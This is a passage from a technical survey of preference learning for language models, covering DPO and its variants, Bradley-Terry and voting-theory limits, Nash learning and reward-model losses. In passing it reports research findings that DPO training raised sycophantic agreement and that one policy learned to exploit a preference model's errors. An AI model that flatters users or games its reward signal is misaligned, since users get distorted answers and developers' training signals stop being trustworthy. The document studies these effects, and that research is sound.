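| 80% | 0.800 | 0.535 | 0.574 | 0.507 |
| 99% | 0.990 | 0.613 | 0.620 | 0.512 |
| 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.666 | 0.622 | 0.512 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.622 | 0.512 |

Azar and colleagues tested both losses on three answers that formed a perfect ranking, with each pair compared once. The policy trained with DPO ended up always choosing the top answer at every β they tried, while the one trained with IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. They expected answers that never win to be more common in real data than answers that always win, because a small data set contains many answers that appear only once.

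These tests involved three or four abstract options and no language model. They confirm the mathematics, but they don't show how much the problem matters when a network with billions of weights makes a few passes over its data. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) reports that using IPO on freshly collected comparisons is equivalent to finding a Nash equilibrium by self-play.

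### Early stopping and softer targets

Azar and colleagues acknowledged that developers can also limit the problem by stopping early. The gap starts at zero and grows gradually, so a short run ends before it becomes very large. *MINT* (2026) describes a typical case, in which the developers trained a model for emotional support on 1,956 pairs and kept the version with the lowest loss on 224 other pairs. That loss fell from 0.69 to 0.34 and levelled off, and the average gap between the implied rewards reached about 1.8.

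Early stopping answers the practical objection. But the length of training and the size of each step then also affect how far the policy moves, so β no longer has the exact meaning it has in the derivation.

Another remedy is to stop treating every result as certain. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which a choice the reward model makes with only 55% confidence counts as a correspondingly weak preference. RankNet's loss allowed targets between 0 and 1 for the same purpose. With a target of 0.55, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.2, and even with a target of 0.95 it is lowest at a gap of only 2.9. This remedy works only if the confidence figures are roughly right.

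### KTO and SimPO

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, did without pairs altogether. KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad, which are easier to collect than comparisons. Its name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge gains and losses against a reference point. For a good answer, the loss is

loss = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln(π / ρ) − z)))

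where z is an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the reference model on average. For a bad answer, the sign of the exponent changes. KTO therefore keeps DPO's implied reward and the logistic function, but it compares an answer with a general standard instead of a rival. It also drops the logarithm, so the loss is not a Bradley-Terry likelihood.

KTO's loss omits the logarithm used in DPO's, so very surprising examples have little effect on training. If the policy implies odds of 1,000 to 1 against a label, the slope of KTO's loss is about 0.001, while the slope of DPO's would be 0.999 for an equally surprising comparison. This protects the policy from mislabelled answers, but Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn. They reported that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test, replacing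 DPO with KTO raised the score on school mathematics problems from 40.0 to 53.5.

They also proved that DPO's best policy can favour an answer that most people reject. This happens if the reference model strongly favours that answer, as in the example where C remained more likely than A. But the KL penalty causes this, and RLHF's best policy does the same.

*SimPO* stays closer to the Bradley-Terry model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) noticed that a policy can give the preferred answer the higher implied reward under DPO and still be more likely to write the rejected one. This happens, for example, if the preferred answer's probability is 0.10 under the reference model and 0.15 under the policy, while the rejected answer's is 0.20 under both. After DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average log probability per token in only about half of their training pairs.

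They therefore used that average, multiplied by β, as the reward r, and subtracted a fixed margin, γ:

P(w beats l) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_w − r_l − γ)))

SimPO uses the Bradley-Terry model with a home advantage, like the one chess statisticians use for playing white, but the advantage always goes to the rejected answer. The preferred answer has to lead by γ to reach a probability of 1/2. SimPO needs no reference model, which saves memory, but without a KL penalty the policy no longer solves RLHF's optimisation problem. Meng and colleagues rely on small training steps and varied data to keep the policy from drifting too far from the starting model.

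They compared these methods on two versions of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, which also acted as the judge, after an adjustment for length:

| Method | Base version | Instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 17.1% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 20.3% |
| KTO | 13.1% | 24.5% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |

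IPO did worse than DPO on both versions, so preventing infinite gaps did not produce a better model here. KTO also did worse than DPO, contrary to what Ethayarajh and colleagues had found. Each team reported the best results for its own method, so small differences deserve caution. But SimPO also has some support from human votes, since training with it moved Google's Gemma-2-9B model from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena.

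All these papers cite Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, unlike the OpenAI and Anthropic papers of 2019 to 2022. Rafailov and colleagues also cite Luce and Plackett for the ranking version of the model. The names probably reappeared because DPO's derivation depends on a particular property of the model.

### DPO in models of 2025 and 2026

Developers of open models still use DPO, usually as one stage among several. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), DPO and reinforcement learning as the three main parts of current recipes. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses DPO after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a short DPO run after the model has learned from a larger one and before reinforcement learning.

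Other developers use online DPO, in which the policy generates new answers during training and an automatic judge or reward model scores them. Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026) uses it as the last training stage for its reasoning models, after reinforcement learning, to improve their conversation. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes both ordinary DPO on 245,898 fixed pairs and online DPO with a β of 0.1. Online DPO avoids training on answers the current policy would no longer generate, but it again requires the separate judge that the original method had removed.

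The comparisons often don't come from people, either. For many of Olmo 3's pairs, the developers took the preferred answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion, assuming the larger model's was better. The idea is that the difference in quality matters more than how good either answer is. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on the same kind of pairs. At first, DPO made that model less accurate than it had been after supervised fine-tuning. After its developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work among its specialised parts, DPO improved its answers without harming its reasoning.

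Training on pairs like these can also teach a model unintended behavior. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. The choice of comparisons was at least partly responsible, because the rate was lower when the researchers used only pairs judged by a GPT model than when they used only pairs based on model size.

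Some developers manage without DPO. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that a small amount of DPO reduced attempts to use tools that didn't exist, but the released model does not rely on it because reinforcement learning worked about as well. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes training a later model for human preferences mainly through RLHF, with a reward model that reasons in text before judging. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the recipes for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, two leading Chinese model families, alternate supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with no DPO stage. None of these reports covers the strongest closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so they don't show whether those models use DPO.

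## Preferences that one score cannot represent

Reward models and DPO both assume that one score per answer can account for people's choices. That assumption can fail because preferences are circular (A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A) or because different people want different things. The fitting procedure produces scores in either case, and the scores alone don't show that the assumption has failed.

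### Cycles and stochastic transitivity

Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. If they compare every pair equally often, each answer wins half its comparisons, so maximum likelihood gives all three the same score. The model then predicts 50% for every pair. Its average log loss is 0.693, the same as for guessing, while a model with a separate probability for each pair would reach 0.611.

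Stochastic transitivity is a family of rules that exclude such cycles. Suppose A beats B and B beats C at least half the time. The weak rule requires A to beat C at least half the time. The strong rule requires A to beat C at least as often as in the more one-sided of the other two results. Fang and colleagues note that the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models both satisfy the strong rule, but the Bradley-Terry model is stricter still. If A beats B two-thirds of the time, and B beats C two-thirds of the time, the requirements are:

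| Rule | How often A must beat C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 1/2 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 2/3 |
| Bradley-Terry model | Exactly 4/5 |

Preferences can have a clear order and still not fit the model exactly. If A beat C 70% of the time, the fitted model would rank them A, B, C, but it would predict that A beats B 63% of the time, B beats C 63%, and A beats C 74%.

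A single score can fit preferences perfectly only if every cycle of wins is equally likely in either direction. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) puts this as a requirement that the logarithms of the odds add up to zero around every cycle. In the 70% cycle they add up to 2.54. The paper adds that preferences can pass this test and still produce the wrong scores. A steady preference for familiar formats or concise answers fits one score perfectly, even if people would choose differently after careful thought.

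One person's preferences can form a cycle if a different quality decides each comparison. A group's preferences can also form a cycle, even when no member's do. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three people. From best to worst, one ranks three options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Social-choice theorists, who study how groups make decisions, call this a Condorcet cycle.

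### How common cycles are

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that a reward model can match the majority's choice on every pair of answers only if there is no Condorcet cycle. They also proved that with three or more labellers, the chance of at least one cycle quickly approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. The second result assumes that each labeller's ranking is drawn at random from a family of distributions that includes one in which all orders are equally likely.

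But one cycle among many answers may not matter much. If three labellers rank answers in random order, any three answers form a cycle only 1 time in 18. Ten answers contain 120 sets of three, so we should expect about seven cycles. These cycles appear because only three people voted. In the wider population, each answer in a pair would be preferred half the time, which the Bradley-Terry model describes perfectly with equal scores. Real answers also differ in quality, so labellers agree more often than they would if they ranked at random.

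Measured rates of cycles are scarce, partly because ordinary preference data can't reveal them. Finding a cycle requires comparing all three pairs among three answers, but many datasets contain only one pair per request. A ranking by one labeller can't contain a cycle. Bradley's 1954 test would need about 16 judgments of each pair to detect the 70% cycle reliably.

Munos and colleagues published win rates for every pair among 14 versions of a summarising model, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. The win rates form a cycle in two of the 364 possible sets of three versions. In one, the version trained with RLHF beat a second version 51.1% of the time, the second beat a third 50.1% of the time, and the third beat the RLHF version 50.1% of the time. Every win rate in the two cycles differs from 50% by less than the margin of error, so both cycles may be due to chance. But the win rates are averages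 over many requests, which could hide cycles among individual answers. How often people or AI judges produce such cycles remains uncertain.

Munos and colleagues trained a reward model and a model that judges pairs directly, using the same model size and the same comparisons of summaries. The reward model predicted 76% of people's choices and the pairwise model 78%. If every comparison had belonged to a 70% cycle, a pairwise model could have reached 70% and a single score at most 57%. The small gap is some indirect evidence that strong cycles were rare. However, the test included only choices that labellers had made with high confidence, and cycles are probably less common among those.

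### When a majority loses

Now suppose 51% of people rank the answers A, B, C and 49% rank them B, C, A. There is no cycle, since a majority prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the Bradley-Terry model still puts B first:

| Comparison | People who prefer the first | Prediction after fitting |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 51% | 33% |
| A against C | 51% | 69% |
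| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted strengths are about 4.5 for B, 2.2 for A and 1 for C. B comes first because it wins most often. When each is compared once with the other two, B wins 1.49 times on average, A 1.02 times and C 0.49 times.

This isn't obviously a mistake. B may be the better compromise, because 49% of people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. But B's lead depends on C, and A would come first if C made up less than 2% of the answers. The formula assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and when that assumption is false, the fitted order of two answers can depend on a third. Munos and colleagues proved that whenever the Bradley-Terry model doesn't hold exactly, the fitted rewards depend on how often each answer appears in the data.

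### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the person is, which instructions they followed, or a momentary lapse of attention. The paper proves that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such choices ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a score for each answer that can be set independently, with a small penalty to keep the scores finite.

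The Borda count is an old voting rule. With three candidates, each voter gives 2 points to the first choice, 1 to the second and none to the last. In the example, B receives 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 2 = 1.49 points per voter, the same as its number of wins.

This result is closely related to Zermelo's theorem about balanced tournaments, but it concerns voters' preferences instead of chess results. Siththaranjan and colleagues credit a 2014 machine-learning paper by Rajkumar and Agarwal with similar results, and also cite it for the Bradley-Terry formula.

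Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a count of wins leaves out how much people care. In their example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose including this information lowers the benefit by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 10 units for the other 20%. The average gain is 1.2 units, but the answer with the information loses 80% of comparisons. They proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data, because people don't report the strength of their preferences. The fit does get the order right if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every answer. They also warn that following the people with the most extreme preferences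 could be dangerous.

Borda voting can also reward dishonesty. Everyone prefers B to C, but if the 51% who prefer A pretend to rank the options A, C, B, the points become 1.02 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.98 for B, so A now wins. Labellers who know how developers will use their answers have the same incentive to misrepresent their preferences.

Pairwise data may not even show that different groups exist. If half of all people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone chose at random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that finding hidden groups requires rankings of at least three answers.

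### Giving each answer a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed learning a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, the network produces an average, m, and a standard deviation, σ, and the probability is

P(i beats j) = Φ((m_i − m_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j²))

This is the Thurstone model without the assumption that every item varies by the same amount. A second version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each of several possible scores.

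They tested both on Anthropic's comparisons, half of which people had judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They then checked how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The cautious versions score each answer at the 1st percentile, near the bottom of its range.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Correct on helpfulness |
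|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Most of the benefit came from caution. Without it, the two new versions preferred the harmful answer 30.5% and 32.1% of the time, more often than the ordinary model. The test covered only reward models, so it doesn't show how a policy trained on them would behave.

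### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, replaced the reward model with a preference model, which takes a request and two answers and gives the probability that a person would prefer the first. These probabilities don't have to fit any set of scores, so the model can represent cyclic preferences.

They then look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies each try to write the preferred answer. In the 70% cycle, a policy that always gives A loses 70% of the time to one that always gives C. The equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time, so no answer beats it more than half the time.

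The equilibrium is also less sensitive to small changes in preferences. If C beats A 69% of the time instead of 70%, A wins slightly more often overall than B or C, so a policy that maximises reward without a KL penalty always gives A. The equilibrium policy gives A and C 34% of the time each and B 32%.

Munos and colleagues argue that Nash learning can therefore reflect diverse preferences better. But Liu and colleagues proved that, without a KL penalty, the equilibrium mixes answers only when no single answer beats every other by a majority. When 51% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 49% rank them B, C, A, a majority prefers A to each of the others. Nash learning then always gives A, which 49% of people rank last, whereas maximising reward always gives B.

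Training a policy against itself can send it round in circles without settling. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, uses as the opponent a blend of the current policy and the reference model. Each round follows the rule

new π is proportional to blend × e^(η × P(answer beats blend))

where η sets the size of the step. They proved that with a KL penalty the policy converges to the equilibrium. The proof applies to a table with a separate probability for each answer, so it doesn't cover the neural networks they trained.

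### Highest reward or most wins

Maximising reward and maximising the chance of winning can lead to different policies even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers, here called X, Y and Z, which have strengths of 1, 9 and 2. The table shows how often the answer in each row beats the one in each column.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
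| X | 1/2 | 1/10 | 1/3 |
| Y | 9/10 | 1/2 | 9/11 |
| Z | 2/3 | 2/11 | 1/2 |

An unconstrained policy should always give Y, which has the highest reward and beats both other responses. But the policy might instead be required to give X exactly twice as often as Y. A strong KL penalty can have roughly this effect if the reference model tends to give X.

The policy with the highest average reward then gives X two-thirds of the time and Y one-third. Its average reward is 1/3 × ln 9, or 0.73, compared with ln 2, or 0.69, for always giving Z. But Z beats this mixture with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 2/11, or 50.5%, because Y's large lead adds a lot to the average reward while Y's win rate can't exceed 100%.

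The difference in this example is only half a percentage point, and the example doesn't show how large it is in practice. IPO also replaced log odds with the chance of winning, but it measures that chance against a fixed set of opponents, while Nash learning's opponent changes during training.

### Experiments and costs

Munos and colleagues tested Nash learning on the summaries of Reddit posts that Stiennon and colleagues had used. They used PaLM 2 to compare 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies, which gave a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points.

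| Policy | Wins against the RLHF policy |
|---|---|
| Nash-MD, 12.5% weight on the reference model | 59.8% |
| Nash-MD, 37.5% weight | 56.1% |
| Self-play | 48.9% |
| Nash-MD, 75% weight | 28.4% |
| Trained only to beat the reference model | 14.8% |

Of the 12 policies trained with a preference model, two clearly beat RLHF and five clearly lost to it. The policy in the last row beat the reference model 94% of the time but did badly against everything else, perhaps because it had learned to exploit the preference model's errors. Munos and colleagues said they were demonstrating the method, not trying to prove it superior. They had not tuned either method thoroughly, and no people judged the results.

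Nash learning also takes more computing. Each training step needs two new answers, and writing the opponent's answer requires running both the current policy and the reference model for every token. A reward model can pick the best of 128 finished answers in 128 runs, while comparing every pair takes 8,128 runs.

One practical advantage of a preference model is that, in principle, its predictions don't depend on which pairs people compared, so developers could keep improving the same model as the policy changes. With limited data, the model will still be less accurate on unfamiliar answers.

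### Testing reward models as voting rules

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, judged reward models by two standards from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the final ranking must place the preferred answer higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can produce that ranking, it must be the final ranking.

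In the 51–49 example, the fit breaks the second rule because it ranks the answers B, A, C, while the majority ranking is A, B, C. The fit still satisfies Pareto optimality when every answer has its own score and people compare all pairs equally often, because an answer that everyone prefers to another also wins more in total. Ge and colleagues proved that the fit can violate Pareto optimality when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features.

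Suppose we describe four answers by their detail and politeness:

| Answer | Detail | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 1 |
| Medium, blunt | 1 | 0 |
| Medium, slightly politer | 1 | 0.1 |
| Long | 3 | 2 |

Sixty percent of people want as much detail as possible and 40% want as little as possible. Everyone prefers the politer of two equally detailed answers, so everyone prefers the polite medium-detail answer to the blunt one. With equal numbers of comparisons, the fitted weights are about 0.21 for detail and −0.05 for politeness, so the blunt answer gets the higher score.

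This happens because the long answer has three times as much detail as the medium ones, but the same 60% of people prefer each of them to the short answer. A weighted sum predicts a larger majority for a larger difference in detail. Since the long answer is also the politest, a negative weight on politeness brings the prediction closer to 60%.

The theorem covers most common losses, including the hinge loss, so replacing the logistic function doesn't help. Ge and colleagues designed a different rule, based on how many rivals each answer beats by a majority, that satisfies both standards. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) later introduced a practical algorithm that violated the two standards less often than a linear Bradley-Terry model on artificial and real data.

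These results matter less when developers train the whole reward model, because training can then change the features as well as their weights. Ge and colleagues also assume that every voter ranks the same answers, which is rare in real data. But the 51–49 problem remains even when a model is flexible enough to give each answer its own score.

### What the fit finds when the model is wrong

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data and don't assume that true scores exist. They proved that the Bradley-Terry model holds if, for each request, the preferred answer and the rejected answer come from two independent draws. The score is then

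u = ln(p₊ / p₋)

where p₊ is the probability of drawing an answer as the preferred one, and p₋ the probability of drawing it as the rejected one. If the preferred answer is A, B or C with probability 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the rejected answer is equally likely to be any of them, the strengths are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. They also proved the converse, that a process of this kind can reproduce any Bradley-Terry preferences.

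Some developers meet this condition unintentionally when they take the preferred answer from a strong language model and the rejected one from a weak model, as Olmo 3's developers did for many of its pairs. The score then measures how much more likely the strong model was than the weak one to write the answer, which may not be the same as quality. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the condition is likely to fail when someone creates the preferred answer by editing the rejected one.

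When people's preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, fitting it gives the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the real ones, as measured by KL divergence, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. More data can't remove the remaining error. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the model was right, and from 10.2 to 6.6 when it was wrong.

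Liu et al., Munos et al. and Pukdee et al. all cite Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper for the model. Munos et al. also compare rewards to Elo ratings, and Pukdee et al. trace the question of when the model is valid to earlier work by Good, by Luce, and by Bühlmann and Huber.

### The case for one score

One score per answer is still a reasonable first choice. Developers can use the scores to predict which answer people would prefer in pairs that nobody has compared, and to pick the best of many answers with little computation.

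A single score often predicts preferences well, as the two-point gap between Munos and colleagues' models suggests. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, and the models were right 74% to 82% of the time on the same test. But another reward model, which gave each answer one score, had labelled the test pairs. Its labels couldn't contain cycles, so the test couldn't show how much cycles matter.

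The objections matter most for requests for opinions, where the majority's favourite answer may be wrong for many users. If developers know which group or instruction each comparison came from, they can fit a separate Bradley-Terry model for each group or instruction and decide openly how to combine the scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention this option for helpfulness and harmlessness, but note that developers often lack the necessary records.

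## Answers compared only once: why the model still works, and its rivals

A chess player's rating becomes more reliable with every game, but an answer in a preference dataset usually appears in only one comparison, which gives almost no information about its quality. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) asked why the Bradley-Terry model works under these conditions.

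Reward modelling has far fewer comparisons per item than Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models had met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, with each model taking part in over 26,000 on average. A typical preference dataset has N answers and only N/2 comparisons, so each answer is compared only once. Estimating a separate score for each of N answers from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. For 100,000 answers, that is about 1.2 million comparisons, ignoring constants, but the dataset would have only 50,000.

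### One function for all the answers

Sun and colleagues reply that a reward model estimates one function of the text's features rather than a separate score for each answer, so every comparison helps to fit it. Suppose an answer's score is a weight, w, times the number of the user's questions it addresses, and w is 0.693. If 1,000 comparisons each involve two answers, one of which addresses one more question than the other, they estimate w with a standard error of about 0.07, even though no answer appears twice.

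Statisticians had used this idea long before language models. Sun and colleagues cite a 1973 paper by Springall, who made the Bradley-Terry score a weighted sum of features, and a 1988 paper by Böckenholt, who treated the model as a form of logistic regression.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the longer version of the paper, also sets out what the formula assumes about labellers. Each answer has a fixed true score, and each labeller adds an independent personal bias that follows the extreme-value distribution. As in McFadden's account of travellers, the randomness comes from which person is asked.

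### How fast the error shrinks

Sun and colleagues then proved that a neural network fitted with the pairwise loss approaches the true preference probabilities as comparisons accumulate. They assume that a fixed list of d numbers describes each request and answer, that the true reward changes smoothly with those numbers, that very one-sided pairs are rare, and that training gets close to the lowest possible loss. Leaving out factors that change more slowly, the error is proportional to

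n^(−(1 + α)b / ((1 + α)b + d))

where n is the number of comparisons, b measures how smooth the reward is, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how rare the one-sided pairs are.

With b = 2 and α = 1, the power is −4/(4 + d). If ten numbers describe each answer (d = 10), halving the error takes about 11 times as many comparisons. With 1,280 numbers (d = 1,280), as in the reward model of Ziegler and colleagues, it takes about 4 × 10^96 times as many. So the proof shows that the method works with unlimited comparisons, but doesn't explain why tens of thousands are enough in practice. The reward probably depends mainly on a few combinations of those numbers, which the language model had already learned to compute from ordinary text.

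### Only the order matters, sometimes

Sun and colleagues next argue that the probabilities needn't be right. If a developer generates 500 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, any reward model that puts the answers in the right order will make the same choice. They call this property order consistency. Developers can pursue it with the Bradley-Terry model, but also with other methods, as long as labellers are right more often than not and make fewer mistakes when the difference in quality is larger.

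They also proved a guarantee that links agreement with noisy labels to agreement with the true order, but it is weak. A model that reproduces 99% of the labels is guaranteed, at best, to put 60% of pairs in the right order. Below about 94% agreement there is no guarantee, and InstructGPT's reward models predicted people's choices only about 72% of the time.

Order is also not enough for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because the size of the gaps between rewards affects the policy. Doubling every reward keeps the order but has the same effect as halving the penalty's coefficient, β. The argument therefore applies to picking the best of many answers, but less well to RLHF as used to train InstructGPT.

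### An ordinary classifier instead

If the reward only needs to put answers in the right order, a simpler method is enough. Sun and colleagues split each pair into two examples, label one answer "won" and the other "lost", and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the text. The reward is the logarithm of the predicted odds of winning.

Suppose each answer's opponent is equally likely to have a strength of 4, 2 or 1. The table shifts the Bradley-Terry scores so that B's is zero.

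| Answer | Bradley-Terry score | Chance of winning | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.693 | 65.6% | 0.644 |
| B | 0 | 50.0% | 0 |
| C | −0.693 | 34.4% | −0.644 |

The order is the same and the gaps are slightly smaller. The classifier estimates an answer's chance of beating a random rival, which the Borda count also measures. It ignores how strong each opponent was, which was Zermelo's objection to counting wins in unfinished tournaments. The objection is weaker here because the same language model usually writes both answers and they are paired at random.

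To compare the methods, Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 small experiments. The six language models were Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without extra training on example answers, and the requests came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. An existing reward model labelled the comparisons. They varied its error rate from 5% to 38% and the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. Each trained reward model then picked the best of 500 answers, and the labelling model scored the chosen answer.

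The classifiers generally did better, and their lead grew as the labels got noisier, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. People disagree about language-model answers far more often than that, so the result seems to count against the pairwise loss. It is also surprising, because the simulated mistakes followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. But the experiments used no human judgments, and they trained only small networks and decision trees on fixed lists of features, while developers usually train the whole language model.

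### Comparing answers to different requests

Neither method requires the two answers to respond to the same request. Sun and colleagues argue that mixing requests gives better labels, because the answers then tend to differ more in quality. In one of their examples, labellers judge 67.5% of same-request pairs correctly. This rises to 72.5% for mixed pairs if the average quality of answers varies as much between requests as answer quality varies within a single request.

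Mixed pairs also produced better reward models in the experiments. The gain was largest when the two answers to each request were the middle two of ten, and mostly disappeared when they were the best and worst.

This seems to conflict with their advice to avoid pairs whose rewards are far apart because the size of such a gap is hard to estimate. But a shared function learns most from pairs with a moderate gap. With a single feature, the most informative gap is about 2.4, where the better answer wins 92% of the time.

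The larger doubt is whether people can compare answers to different requests. They may struggle to judge whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre proof. The simulated labeller always returned a preference, but if it was trained only on pairs of answers to the same request, its training did not make its scores comparable across requests.

### Changes to the loss since 2023

Most researchers have kept the pairwise loss and modified it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual complaints, including that the formula doesn't allow ties, that it reduces every quality to one number, and that the resulting models favour long answers.

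**Margins.** One fix is to subtract a margin from the gap between the two rewards, as SimPO does. With rewards of 1.0 and 0.3, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.40 to 0.85. If people prefer A to C four times out of five, the same margin also widens the best-fitting gap from 1.39 to 2.15, so the gap no longer gives the odds. A fixed margin adds no information about what people want, but a margin that is larger for clearer preferences can. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) takes this approach, arguing that a reward model should learn how far apart two answers are as well as which is better.

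**Ties.** *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on generating video, reports that the ordinary loss often leaves sizeable gaps in reward between videos that people judged equal. It gives ties their own probability, controlled by a constant, k, set to 5. If k works like the constant in Rao and Kupper's 1967 model, two equally good videos tie two-thirds of the time. The paper reports that tied pairs now get nearly equal rewards, while clear winners keep their lead.

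**Distributions.** *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single reward with a probability for each rating on a fixed scale, much like the categorical model of Siththaranjan and colleagues. The chance that one answer beats another is the chance that its rating is higher. Suppose the ratings are 1, 2 and 3, with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for one answer and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the other. The first wins with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.63. With continuous ratings and extreme-value distributions of a fixed shape, the method becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

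The best version of the new method averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks, 2.9 to 7.4 points more than nine public models. A Bradley-Terry model from DeepSeek, with 27 billion parameters, averaged 68.6%. But on PPE-P, the benchmark of human preferences, DeepSeek's model had the highest score of all the models compared (68.3%, against 63.9% for the best version of the new method). The models also differed in size and training data, so the differences in scores can't be attributed entirely to the change of loss.

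**Unfinished answers.** The pairwise loss normally uses only the reward at an answer's last token. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) adds two penalties, one for differences between the model's outputs at earlier tokens and the final reward, and one for jumps between its outputs at neighbouring tokens. With a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy from the first half of each answer rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on complete answers barely changed (93.5% to 93.6%). The benefit is mostly practical, because the reward model can also replace the second network that PPO normally needs to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. This cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, with no loss of quality.

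Some researchers also train the reward model to give more than one score. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes training a Bradley-Terry score together with separate ratings for several qualities, and includes a proof that more accurate ratings also limit errors in ranking the answers.

### Judges that write out their reasoning

*RRC* (2026) divides mainstream reward models into those that output a number and those that write text. The latter, called generative reward models, are language models acting as judges. In the common pairwise version, the judge reads a request and two answers, writes a critique of both, and says which is better.

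Developers usually train such judges by reinforcement learning on the same human comparisons that a Bradley-Terry model would use. In a popular algorithm called GRPO, the judge makes several attempts at one comparison. Each verdict scores 1 if it matches the human label and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight attempts are right, each right one counts as +0.58 and each wrong one as −1.73.

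With only two possible verdicts, a judge can be right by luck. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared judges' critiques with human ones. Flawed critiques accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44% of those from a smaller model trained as a judge. In mathematics, right answers with invalid reasoning were very rare. Giving judges a bonus when their main criticisms matched a person's improved both verdicts and critiques. However, another language model decided what counted as a match, and Wang and colleagues had checked that method on only 49 examples.

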